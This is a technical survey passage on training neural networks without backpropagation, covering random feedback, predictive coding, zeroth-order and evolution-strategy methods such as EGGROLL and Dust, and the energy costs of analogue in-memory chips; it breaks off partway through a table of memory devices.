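In a deep network, each layer multiplies the activations h of the layer below by its weights to get sums a, then applies a function f such as the ReLU. Its weights change by −η δ hᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the layer's error signal. The methods differ only in how they compute δ for a hidden layer:

| Method | Error signal |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | δ = (Wᵀ δ_above) ⊙ f′(a) |
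| Feedback alignment | δ = (B δ_above) ⊙ f′(a) |
| Direct feedback alignment | δ = (B e) ⊙ f′(a) |

Here W holds the weights of the layer above, δ_above is that layer's error signal, B is a fixed random matrix, e is the error at the output, f′ is the slope of f, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Feedback alignment removes the need for matching weights, but the error still has to pass through the layers in turn. Direct feedback alignment (DFA), which Nøkland proposed in 2016, sends the output error straight to every layer, so all the layers can update at once when the forward pass ends. Both methods still have to store activations because the update uses h and a.

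### Where random feedback fails

On small networks the loss of accuracy can be modest. In *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026) trained a plain three-layer network on MNIST and got 98.7 percent accuracy with backpropagation, 98.4 with feedback alignment and 98.2 with DFA. The loss was larger with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, where the three methods reached 44.2, 35.0 and 34.5 percent.

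Deep convolutional networks are much harder to train this way. On CIFAR-100, DFA scored 1 percent with VGG-16, a 16-layer network, which is no better than guessing. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) reports that plain feedback alignment reached 1.4 percent with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections. The paper recommends rescaling the activations within each batch and using a newer update rule called Muon. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so the matrix that carries its error back repeats a few numbers in a regular pattern. A random matrix has no such pattern, so training cannot bring the filter to match it.

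Learned feedback weights avoid this problem. In Weight Mirror, a 2019 method, the feedback weights gradually learn to match the forward ones. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, lists its ImageNet error with the ResNet-50 network as 23.4 percent, against 22.9 for backpropagation. Separate feedback weights can therefore come close to backpropagation's accuracy if they are learned well. But the error still travels layer by layer, so Weight Mirror offers little advantage on a GPU. Sending the error directly to each layer is harder to make work, even with learned weights. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) reports that training with learned direct feedback at ImageNet scale was unstable or much less accurate, so the researchers went back to layer-by-layer feedback.

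### Scaling laws for direct feedback alignment

Direct feedback alignment (DFA) looked more promising for transformers, and a modest loss of quality might be acceptable if DFA saved enough computation. Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* by training GPT-like language models with 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of English web text. These were the largest models anyone had trained with DFA.

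They gave DFA several advantages. They tuned its settings separately, replaced the ReLU's slope in the feedback with a smoother one, and applied DFA only once per transformer block, with ordinary backpropagation inside the block. This backpropagation brings the actual compute back to nearly 6 FLOP per parameter and token, but they counted only 4 for DFA, as if there were no backpropagation inside the blocks.

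They then fitted a curve to the best loss reached at each amount of computation, assuming that loss is proportional to computation raised to a negative power. For a control group of "shallow" models, they trained only the top block. The last two columns are derived from the fitted exponents.

| Method | Exponent | Fall in loss from 10 times the computation | Computation needed to cut loss by 10% |
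|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −0.071 | 15% | 4.4 times |
| DFA | −0.040 | 9% | 14 times |
| Top block only | −0.019 | 4% | about 260 times |

DFA did train the lower layers, since it beat the shallow models. But it was worse than backpropagation at every compute budget tested, and the gap widened with scale. On backpropagation's curve, using a third less computation raises the loss by only about 3 percent, so DFA's loss could be at most 3 percent higher for it to break even. Even if a co-processor did all the backward work and weight updates, and none of that computation were counted, the margin would be only about 8 percent, and DFA's loss exceeded that too. An optical machine that computes the random feedback with light would therefore not make DFA competitive just by eliminating that step's digital computation.

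The fit covers only a ninefold range of model sizes. Filipovich and colleagues did not fully explore learning-rate schedules, though they doubted that doing so would close so large a gap. Their 2022 result applies to fixed random feedback, and newer methods train the feedback.

### GrAPE: feedback that learns from forward passes

GrAPE, the method that Caillon and colleagues propose, keeps DFA's direct connections but adjusts them during training. For each layer, the ideal feedback matrix depends on J, a table of how strongly each output responds to each of the layer's activations. Backpropagation would reveal J, but GrAPE estimates it during the forward pass:

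1. Choose a random list p of small changes to the layer's activations.
2. Compute alongside the forward pass how the outputs would respond. This gives the product Jp, a forward gradient.
3. Multiply Jp by pᵀ to get a rough estimate of the whole table. Any single estimate is poor, but the average over many random choices of p is exactly J.
4. Turn the layer's feedback matrix slightly towards the estimate, then update the weights as in DFA.

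Caillon and colleagues prove that the estimate points in the right direction on average. Their guaranteed minimum for the cosine between the estimate and the true direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) is √(2/(πn)) times a factor of at most 1, where n is the layer's width. At GPT-2's width of 768, this minimum is at most 0.03, so a single estimate may be nearly useless. Averaging over a batch helps, but wide layers remain noisy.

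They also ran versions with "calibration", which used real backpropagation for one batch per epoch to limit the resulting drift. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, that was about one batch in 195. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last row. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images. Perplexity is e to the power of the next-token loss, so lower is better.

| Task | Backpropagation | DFA | GrAPE | DFA, calibrated | GrAPE, calibrated |
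|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 70.3 | 1.0 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 71.4 | 24.3 | 29.3 | 62.4 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-56, Tiny ImageNet | 56.9 | 15.3 | 20.2 | 48.4 | 51.7 |
| Transformer, Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 29.8 | 52.0 | 42.3 | 42.7 | 33.1 |

GrAPE beats DFA in every case, but on ResNet-56 most of the improvement comes from the occasional backpropagation steps. Adding these steps to plain DFA raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 38 points, and learned feedback adds less than 5 more. Caillon and colleagues call the size of the backpropagation steps' effect surprising. The transformer gains more from learned feedback, although it still uses backpropagation inside its attention layers.

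A perplexity of 33.1 instead of 29.8 means the loss is about 3 percent higher. According to the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, this is equivalent to wasting almost half of the computation, though the law may not hold exactly for such a small data set.

GrAPE currently takes 6 to 20 percent longer per step than DFA or backpropagation because the software still updates layers one at a time. A prototype that updated them in parallel ran about three times as fast as backpropagation, but it was tested on transformers only 128 units wide. Such small layers leave most of a GPU idle, which exaggerates the benefit of parallel updates. Filipovich and colleagues pointed out that large runs already use about half of a chip's peak speed, so better parallelism could at most double their throughput.

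### Error diffusion and non-negative weights

Kaneko's error diffusion rule trains networks without random matrices or a copy of the forward weights. *A Basic Evaluation of Neural Networks Trained with the Error Diffusion Learning Algorithm* (Fujita, 2025) describes it in full. The rule divides each layer into two streams of units. Connections within a stream are excitatory, connections between streams are inhibitory, and every weight is a non-negative number that sets only the connection's strength.

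With one output, this wiring makes a single shared error sign enough to set the direction of every update in every layer. More activity in the output's own stream always raises the output, either by exciting it or by inhibiting something that suppresses it, while more activity in the other stream always lowers it. If the output is too low, training should therefore strengthen the first stream and weaken the second.

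With ten classes there are ten errors, and one hidden unit can help one class while hurting another. A 2026 extension of the rule assigns hidden units to the classes in rotation, and each unit learns only from its own class's error. The extension reached 96.7 percent on MNIST and 61.7 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.6 and 69.1 percent for DFA.

The extension also has three additions, whose importance depends on the dataset:

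- **Layer-specific widths.** Each layer has its own width for the S-shaped activation function, which controls how much error gets through. Removing this did the most damage on MNIST.
- **Centred errors.** The program centres each class's error over the batch. This mattered most on CIFAR-10.
- **An uneven start.** Excitatory weights begin three times as strong as inhibitory ones. This made no difference on MNIST, but CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 5.5 points without it.

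Tuning the method on MNIST alone would have removed a component that it needs for CIFAR-10. The method also trained simulated robots to move, with scores comparable to backpropagation's, though its results varied much more between runs. On Craftax, an open-ended survival game, it did worse than backpropagation but better than direct feedback alignment (DFA).

Non-negative weights suit analogue hardware because many physical quantities cannot go below zero. A resistor cannot have negative conductance, and an optical filter cannot transmit a negative amount of light. Engineers commonly get a signed weight by using two devices and subtracting one signal from the other. In error diffusion, one device can hold each weight, and the wiring determines whether its signal is added or subtracted. The hardware still has to subtract, but always in the same places. It would not necessarily use fewer devices,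 because the two streams need about four times as many weights as an ordinary network.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the cortex. Each layer predicts the activations of the next, and the network tries to minimise an energy:

E = ½ × (sum of squared prediction errors in the hidden layers) + loss

After a forward pass, every prediction is exact, so all the energy is in the loss. The program then holds the weights fixed and adjusts the activations to lower the energy. Once the activations settle, each layer changes its weights to reduce its own remaining prediction error.

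In the worked example, the energy starts at 0.5. Settling moves the hidden activations from 1 and 0.5 to 1.3 and 0.9, which raises the output to 1.5 and halves the energy. The hidden prediction errors are now 0.3 and 0.4. Backpropagation's error shares were 0.6 and 0.8 in size, twice as large, so both methods change the hidden weights in the same direction. In deeper networks the match is only approximate.

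A physical device might settle by itself, but a digital chip has to simulate the process in many small steps. Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025), in *ePC*, found that the signal is multiplied at every layer by the step size, typically 0.01 to 0.1. Even at 0.1, the first signal to arrive ten layers below the output is ten billion times weaker. In a 20-layer test network, the signal took nearly 100 steps to reach the bottom. Training with fewer steps leaves the lowest layers almost random.

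The proposed remedy, ePC, adjusts the prediction errors directly and reaches the same settled state over 100 times faster. With ResNet-18, it scored 92.2 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.4 percent for backpropagation. But it finds the settled state by running the same kind of backward computation as backpropagation several times per batch, so it is useful for studying predictive coding on GPUs but doesn't avoid the backward pass.

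In Seely and Gould's *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026), each layer communicates only with its neighbours. It accumulates its past prediction errors in an extra variable, which strengthens the signal. The method matched backpropagation in networks up to 128 layers deep on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but not with ResNet-18 on harder images. It doubles the memory needed for activations and takes about two settling steps per layer, or 256 for the deepest network.

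Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) got the best result on large images in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. For each batch, they let a 10-layer convolutional network settle twice, once with its output nudged towards the right answer and once with its output nudged away, and used the difference between the two settled states to update the weights. On full-size ImageNet, the right class was missing from the network's top five predictions for 13.2 percent of test images, compared with 12.2 percent with backpropagation. Its top prediction was wrong for 33.8 percent, compared with 32.4 percent with backpropagation.

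Training took 18 days on one A100, while backpropagation took 36 hours. A version that settles only once per batch took 10 days and had a top-five error of 14.0 percent. These times are about what one would expect from the extra arithmetic. If each settling step takes about 4 FLOP per weight, two rounds of ten steps add 80 FLOP per weight to an update that needs only 6 with backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues used unoptimised code and expect compiling it to help, but compiling would not remove the settling steps.

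Only hardware that settles physically could avoid that overhead, and none exists for predictive coding. Goemaere and colleagues think the method is ideally suited to analogue circuits, whereas Kerjan and colleagues think it is unclear whether its energy function and settling process could be built efficiently.

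## Training by random perturbation and evolution strategies

Zeroth-order methods change the network at random, run it forward, and use only the resulting loss to decide which way to move the weights. In their basic form, they send no error signal to the hidden layers, whereas random feedback and predictive coding still send some. Nothing has to be differentiable, so zeroth-order methods also work on networks that round every value to an integer and on devices that nobody can model exactly.

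The drawback is computation, which for the simplest methods grows steeply with the number of weights. Researchers therefore used them mostly on small networks and for fine-tuning. Since late 2025, two methods, EGGROLL and Dust, have pretrained small language models, though they used far more computation than backpropagation would.

### Estimating a gradient from loss values

The basic estimator starts from a random direction v, a list with one random number per weight, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The program moves the weights w a small distance σ along v and measures the loss L, then does the same in the opposite direction. The slope along v is

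s = [L(w + σv) − L(w − σv)] / 2σ

For small σ this equals g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …, where g is the gradient. Multiplying s by v and averaging over N random directions estimates the whole gradient. This works because the average of vᵢvⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so entry i averages to gᵢ.

In the worked example, the output weights were 0.6 and 0.8, with gradients of −1 and −0.5. The table shows estimates of those gradients from two directions, with σ = 0.01 and the other weights fixed.

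| Direction | Loss that way | Loss the other way | Slope | Slope × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.4950 | 0.5050 | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | 0.4851 | 0.5151 | −1.5 | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| Average | | | | (−1, −0.5) |

The first direction alone gives the wrong sign for the second weight. The average over both directions is exactly right, but only because they are at right angles and there are only two weights. With random directions in a large network, the average is only approximate.

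Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, use almost the same formula. Each random change is a member of a population, its score is its fitness, and the update moves the weights towards the fitter members. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives this update as the gradient of a smoothed objective, the average score of many networks scattered around the current one. That average changes gradually even where a single network's score jumps, so rounding does no harm.

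A forward gradient, which GrAPE uses to train its feedback weights, finds the exact slope along a random direction by differentiation instead of by measuring the loss twice, so there is no σ to choose. This adds about one forward pass of computation. But the network must be differentiable, and because the direction is still random, high dimension makes forward gradients worse just as much as it does the basic estimator.

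### Why the number of weights matters

In a large network, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. With d weights and N directions, the expected squared error of the estimate is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. The estimate is therefore the true gradient plus noise that is about √(d/N) times as long. Most of that noise is at right angles to the gradient, which gives

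cosine ≈ √(N / (N + d))

The next table shows this calculation for one million weights. It assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, so the best possible step makes the square of the cosine times as much progress as a step along the true gradient. Testing each random direction takes two forward passes, or 4 FLOP per weight, compared with 6 for a backpropagation update. The last two columns give the computation as a multiple of backpropagation's.

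| Directions | Cosine | Progress per update | Computation per update | Computation for equal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001% | 0.67 | 670,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 67 | 670,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1% | 6,700 | 670,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 50% | 670,000 | 1.3 million |
| 10,000,000 | 0.95 | 91% | 6.7 million | 7.3 million |

In this model, a larger population replaces many tiny updates with fewer, better ones, but doesn't reduce the total computation. It is useful mainly because thousands of chips can test its members at the same time.

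Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) explain in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* that keeping the gradient estimate equally accurate as a model grows requires a number of perturbations proportional to the number of weights. Each forward pass also gets longer, so the computation per update grows with the square of the model's size.

The dependence on d is weaker in real networks than in the table. If the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, noise in the others does little damage, and the number of sharp directions replaces d. This is probably why zeroth-order fine-tuning works at all on models with billions of weights.

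### Perturbing activations instead of weights

Node perturbation also reduces the dimension, by adding noise to a layer's outputs instead of its weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but its gradient for one example is the error at each output multiplied by each input. The forward pass already supplies the inputs, so the program only has to estimate 1,000 output errors. With 1,000 random draws, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients for one example is √(1,000/2,000), or 0.71, compared with 0.03 for the same number of draws on the weights.

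The reduction is similar for a transformer. The 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 have about 85 million weights, but their matrix multiplications produce only about 83,000 outputs per token.

Node perturbation requires recording each layer's input and knowing that the layer multiplies it by weights. It also requires separating the effects of different perturbations, because when noise is added to several layers and many tokens at once, the change in loss at any one token reflects the combined effect of all the noise.

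### MeZO and the memory argument

MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023 for fine-tuning, was the first zeroth-order method to attract much interest for large language models. It uses the two-sided estimate above with a single direction per update. MeZO shifts the weights in place and stores only the random seed, from which it regenerates the direction v to undo the shift or make the update. It stores no activations for a backward pass, no gradient and no running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 14 GB for its 16-bit weights, instead of the 112 GB that backpropagation with Adam needs.

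Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write in *Memory Savings at What Cost?* that the MeZO paper reported using 12 times less memory than ordinary backpropagation, with accuracy within 5 percent of backpropagation's. They object that the MeZO paper and its successors never compared their methods with checkpointed backpropagation, which also saves memory, and often didn't report computation and training time.

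Panchal and colleagues made that comparison with 16 methods, on five text tasks and two question-answering tasks about images. The models had 110 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers froze the main weights in 4-bit form and trained only thin add-on matrices called LoRA adapters, which they made as small as possible so that the perturbation methods would have few dimensions to search.

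Backpropagation with checkpointing was still 4.5 to 31.1 percent more accurate than the zeroth-order and forward-gradient methods, converged 21 to 35 percent faster and needed 3.2 to 3.8 times less computation. The table shows peak memory for fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to sort news articles into four categories.

| Method | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | 11.66 |
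| Zeroth-order, one direction at a time | 5.99 |
| Zeroth-order, several directions in parallel | 17.33 |
| Forward gradient, one direction at a time | 12.21 |
| Forward gradient, several directions in parallel | 60.91 |

Panchal and colleagues describe the memory use as comparable. That is fair for forward gradients, but the zeroth-order method needed only half as much memory as backpropagation, and here it would fit on an 8 GB GPU while backpropagation would not. LoRA also removes part of MeZO's advantage, because backpropagation doesn't need to store gradients or running averages for frozen weights. When a program trains every weight, avoiding that storage accounts for most of the memory MeZO saves.

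Reducing the noise, for example by averaging over more data before each update, raised the accuracy of the perturbation methods by 7.5 to 14 percent but took extra time or memory. With Adam-style updates, the measured slopes sometimes jumped abruptly and destabilised training. Panchal and colleagues conclude that using zeroth-order methods on differentiable language models is misguided. That seems right for ordinary GPUs unless memory is the limit, but it may not apply to analogue devices that cannot run an exact backward pass.

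### EGGROLL and populations of a million

Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining requires large populations, which rules out methods like MeZO that try one direction per update. Their method, EGGROLL (November 2025), tests each member of the population with much less computation.

Ordinary evolution strategies need a separate random matrix, as large as the weight matrix itself, for every member. EGGROLL builds the change to an m-by-n weight matrix W from two thin random matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns:

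E = ABᵀ / √r

With r = 1 and a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, this takes 8,192 random numbers per member instead of 16.8 million. The program never has to build E, because

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx)

The GPU can use the same W for the whole population and add a small correction for each member. The machines then exchange only one score per member instead of gradients. Since they share random seeds, each machine can regenerate every member's change and compute the same update. For models with billions of parameters, EGGROLL was about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies and reached up to 91 percent of the speed of running the model without training.

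The update averages many of these low-rank changes, so it can change the whole matrix. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves that at a width of 4,096, using r = 1 raises the variance of the estimate by only 0.098 percent over unrestricted random changes. The main term in the variance formula is still the number of weights divided by the number of directions, so training needs just as many tests, although each takes less computation.

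They also found that the average update for small r is not exactly the gradient of any single objective, and in an artificial example it pushes the weights away from the best setting. This distortion disappears for quadratic objectives and shrinks with the square of the perturbation size for other smooth ones.

#### The integer language model

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a recurrent language model that works entirely in integers. Backpropagation can't train such a model without workarounds, because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. They used populations of up to 1,048,576, compared with a maximum of 1,440 in a well-known 2017 study of evolution strategies. The integer model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer with 32-bit numbers reached 3.58 when they trained it by backpropagation with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts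 a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weights, as in the worked example.

This is a weak baseline because transformers usually train much better with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The two models also have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. Both results are also poor. The GPT-2 speedrun's target loss of 3.28 per token is about 1.2 bits per byte, assuming 4 bytes per token, and the texts don't differ enough to explain the gap. At 3.4 bits per byte, a model has probably learned little more than which letters tend to follow which.

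EGGROLL also used far more computation than backpropagation would. Each update used only 16 texts. Even if each member of the largest population processed just one of them, 65,536 members processed each text, at 2 FLOP per weight and token. This is more than 20,000 times the computation backpropagation would need for the same text. The experiment shows that evolution strategies can pretrain a model that backpropagation can't train directly, but not that they are preferable for an ordinary Transformer.

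#### After pretraining

EGGROLL compares better with backpropagation when it is used to improve a pretrained model's reasoning. For this task, Sarkar and colleagues found it competitive with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation. Backpropagation has less of an advantage here because GRPO also learns from one score for a whole answer, which makes its gradients noisy.

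Kaya and Hashemi's September 2026 follow-up, LOO-ROLL, improves EGGROLL for this kind of training. EGGROLL tests every random change twice, once added and once subtracted. LOO-ROLL tests each change once and compares its score with the average score of all the other changes. The same number of tests then covers twice as many directions, which halves the squared error. Kaya and Hashemi compared the two methods for equal training time in 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. LOO-ROLL was significantly better in 11 settings, or nine after correction for multiple testing, and significantly worse in none.

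| Model size | Gain on GSM8K (points) | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 12.2 |
| 8 billion | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| 14 billion | 7.9 | 8.1 |

GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and MATH-500 of harder competition problems. These gains are over EGGROLL, not backpropagation, and are not evidence about pretraining.

#### Splitting the model

Chaubard and colleagues address the dimension problem by dividing the model. Their system, SOMA, sorts the training text into clusters and trains a separate small recurrent network on each, with its own loss, so noise in one network doesn't affect the measurements for another. They prove that for N equal parts with separate losses, the relative variance falls to about 1/N. However, the networks can't learn anything jointly, which is a serious drawback for a language model.

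They tested the idea with 8.44 million parameters and about 150 GPU hours on high-end consumer cards (RTX 5090s). Two networks with 64 perturbations per update reached a loss of 1.76 nats (natural-logarithm units) per byte. A single network reached 2.00 to 2.11 with the two-sided estimator and 2.21 with EGGROLL. In the same units, the GPT-2 speedrun's target is about 0.8, and the June 2026 record run with backpropagation took about ten GPU minutes to reach it on faster H100s. SOMA narrows the gap between zeroth-order methods and backpropagation only slightly.

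### Dust

Dust applies node perturbation to transformers. It comes from Q Labs, a small research lab whose investors include Google's Jeff Dean. Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Dust*, present it as the first zeroth-order method to compete with backpropagation at pretraining transformer language models. The procedure for a typical layer is:

1. Run the model without noise and keep the results.
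2. Add independent random noise to the layer's output at every token, and record how the loss at each token changes.
3. Give each token's noise a reward equal to the fall in loss at that token, plus a discounted share of the fall at later tokens, which attention allows it to influence.
4. Average the noise over several draws, weighted by reward, to estimate the error at the layer's output.
5. Multiply this error by the layer's input to get a gradient for the weights, and pass it to an ordinary update rule.

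Each token has its own noise, so one forward pass over thousands of tokens tests thousands of random changes, which Dahal and colleagues call a virtual population.

Dust takes further measures to keep the noise from different places apart, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026) explains. It perturbs different types of layers in separate passes. For the output layer, it perturbs the stored scores for the next token and recomputes only the loss, which takes very little work. Inside attention, it favours noise that moves the attention output in the direction indicated by the error already estimated, rather than using the loss directly. An error estimate from one place thus guides the training of the parts that feed into it, much as in backpropagation, although Dust finds each part's effect by trial.

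#### Results with SGD and with Adam

Dahal and colleagues trained models with 2 million to 243 million parameters on up to 20 million tokens of web text. Dust with 64 draws did better than a transformer version of EGGROLL with a population of 16,384. They extrapolate from their curves to estimate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient than EGGROLL for runs of a million tokens or more. A difference that large is plausible, since perturbing outputs instead of weights reduces the number of unknowns by roughly the width of a layer.

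Larger models also benefited more from large populations. The 243-million-parameter model beat one with 2 million parameters at most population sizes, which contradicts the simplest version of the dimension argument. But these runs were very short: the largest model was trained on at most one token for every 12 parameters, while the GPT-2 run described earlier used about 80 tokens per parameter. Dahal and colleagues also compared Dust's gradient estimates with backpropagation's at scales of up to a billion tokens. The two stayed well aligned, more closely with larger populations, but this is weaker evidence than a completed Dust run of that length.

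How Dust compares with backpropagation depends heavily on the update rule. With plain SGD, Dahal and colleagues found that Dust matched backpropagation at large populations and beat it in several settings, though 机器之心 points out that some of those wins come from fitted curves rather than training runs. With AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, Dust fell behind. On a model with 37.7 million parameters and 10 million training tokens, it reached a loss of 4.167, compared with 3.769 for backpropagation with Adam. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 1.6 and 2.3 percent for the correct next token.

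According to 机器之心, an outside group called SOTAAZ Lab tried to reproduce the results and largely confirmed the figures for one pass over the data with SGD. But it found Dust and backpropagation very close in that setting, without the clear advantage that the paper emphasises. When SOTAAZ Lab gave backpropagation a better update rule or let it make a few more passes over the same data, backpropagation clearly outperformed Dust with far less computation. The result for extra passes matters because the argument for Dust depends on having plenty of computation and little data. Extra passes also put spare computation to use, but need much less of it than Dust.

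#### Computation

Dust's creators acknowledge that it must become several orders of magnitude more efficient before it could replace backpropagation. A rough calculation supports this. One pass of backpropagation over 10 million tokens with the 37.7-million-parameter model takes about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP. At the speeds given earlier for large models, that is 19 seconds on an A100 or 5 seconds on an H100, though such a small model would probably run less efficiently. Dust took 1.76 hours and ended with a worse loss. If it ran on one GPU, it was hundreds of times slower than backpropagation, possibly over a thousand. If it used more GPUs, the difference in computation would be larger.

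### The Noise contest

Q Labs' *Noise* (2026) is a public contest to improve on these results. It fixes the 37.7-million-parameter model, the 10 million training tokens and the validation text, and allows at most one pass over the data. Entrants may not use reverse-mode or forward-mode automatic differentiation, or write a backward pass by hand. They may choose the starting weights, the batch size and how to use their forward passes. One track rewards the lowest loss, with no time limit, and the other rewards the shortest time to reach a loss of 4.2.

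In ten days, entrants cut the time to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds, a factor of about 4,000. They also reduced the best loss from 4.167 to 3.676, below the 3.769 that backpropagation reaches with Adam.

Part of the speed-up may come from more hardware, since the announcement doesn't name the GPUs and one entrant spread the work over several of them. Others wrote faster low-level code, which would help backpropagation too. Backpropagation also reaches the target of 4.2 easily, ending its single pass far below it, and Q Labs publishes no backpropagation time for comparison. For the loss record, the entrants had switched to a newer update rule and averaged weights from different points in training. Backpropagation with the same update rule is still ahead, as Q Labs acknowledges. The contest shows that Dust was very inefficient and that forward passes alone can give a useful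 gradient with much less compute than anyone had shown, but not that they beat backpropagation.

#### How much random search remains

The largest improvement on both tracks came from replacing the random draws with a full Hadamard cycle, a fixed set of patterns of +1 and −1 that are all at right angles to one another. An entry called Boost → Cut made this change. The two directions in the first table of this section, (1, −1) and (1, 1), form the smallest such set, and they recovered the gradient exactly. The same holds for larger sets if the perturbations are small. With 1,024 units, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be about 0.71 for 1,024 random directions, but it is close to 1 for 1,024 Hadamard patterns. Q Labs describes the result as measuring every neuron's credit at every token without a population.

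Another entry that Q Labs highlights estimates the error only at the network's top and gives that same estimate to all the blocks below. It relies on the transformer's shortcut connections, which add each block's output to a running total that reaches the top directly. The method resembles direct feedback alignment, but its feedback path comes from the architecture rather than a random matrix. The shared estimate ignores a block's indirect influence through the blocks above it. Boost → Cut similarly loses some of the credit that passes between tokens, because it freezes attention. Later entrants recovered part of that credit by also measuring how a token affects later ones.

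The winning methods are therefore closer to systematic measurement than to evolution. So far, entrants have made the largest gains by using more of the network's structure. This is in tension with Q Labs' rationale for the project, that generic search with enough computation should eventually beat methods that depend on that structure.

It is also unclear whether the gains will carry over to larger models. A full Hadamard cycle needs at least one pattern per unit, so a layer twice as wide needs twice as many measurements, whereas a backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per weight at any width. Q Labs says that most records refine the previous one and suit this setting, and that scaling up will take more fundamental changes. After the first ten days, Q Labs announced that both tracks would move to 30 million training tokens.

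## How analogue chips compute, and where their energy goes

Much of the case for the training methods above depends on analogue hardware, which might save enough energy to make up for their lower accuracy or extra computation. Analogue chips save a lot of energy when multiplying by a matrix of weights, but the saving in a complete machine is much smaller because the surrounding circuits use energy too.

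### What digital chips spend on moving data

A GPU stores weights in one place and does arithmetic in another, so it has to move every number between them. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) lists energy figures for 7-nanometre chips, the generation of the A100. The table converts the paper's memory figures to energy per 16-bit number. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

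| Operation on a 16-bit number | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Addition | 0.11 |
| Multiplication | 0.21 |
| Reading from a small on-chip memory | 1.9 |
| Reading from HBM2, the stacked memory beside a GPU | 88 |
| Reading from ordinary computer memory | 325 |

Fetching a number from HBM2 memory takes about 400 times as much energy as multiplying it. HBM2 uses about 5.5 picojoules per bit, while *RPU* (2026) gives 3.44 for the newer HBM3e.

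How much this matters depends on how often the chip reuses each number. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models the energy use of an A100 from published measurements of its components, and comes within about 4 percent of the measured energy on single-GPU runs. Its estimates are based on 0.70 picojoules per 16-bit FLOP and 105 picojoules per byte fetched from the GPU's main memory. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip uses each weight it fetches for only one multiplication and one addition. Fetching a 16-bit weight takes 210 picojoules, and the arithmetic takes 1.4.

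In training, one fetch of the weights serves thousands of tokens. By their formulas, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 96 millijoules of arithmetic to process 4,096 tokens. If the GPU works in blocks of 128 by 128 outputs, moving the data takes about another 147 millijoules, of which only 11 go to main memory and the rest to moving numbers between memories on the chip. Data movement thus takes more than half of the energy in training, but a smaller share than in text generation, where it uses far more energy than the arithmetic.

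### A crossbar at work

In-memory computing avoids moving the weights by multiplying where they are stored. The usual circuit is a crossbar, a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. The inputs are voltages on the rows. Each weight is a resistor's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it, measured in siemens.

By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage times the conductance. By Kirchhoff's law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. Suppose two rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and the resistors in one column have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens:

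0.1 V × 10 µS + 0.2 V × 20 µS = 1 µA + 4 µA = 5 µA

The column has multiplied two inputs by two weights and added the products. If the resistors in a second column have conductances of 30 and 5 microsiemens, that column delivers 3 + 1 = 4 microamperes at the same time. A grid of 512 rows and 512 columns does 262,144 multiplications in one step.

The resistors themselves use very little energy. The power in each is the voltage squared times the conductance, which adds up to 0.9 microwatts for the first column. If the chip applies the voltages for 10 nanoseconds, each multiplication and addition uses about 0.0045 picojoules. By Lemieux and Overton's figures, a digital chip needs about 0.1 picojoules to multiply two 8-bit integers and add the result to a 32-bit total, about twenty times as much. But the analogue figure leaves out the energy used by the circuits that set the voltages and read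 the currents.

### Devices that hold a weight

Engineers build these arrays from several kinds of memory:

| Device | How it stores a weight | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Resistive memory (memristor) | Voltage pulses grow or shrink a conducting path through an insulator | Cells differ from one another |
| Phase-change memory | Heat turns part of the cell into conducting crystal or resistive glass | Conductance drifts after writing |
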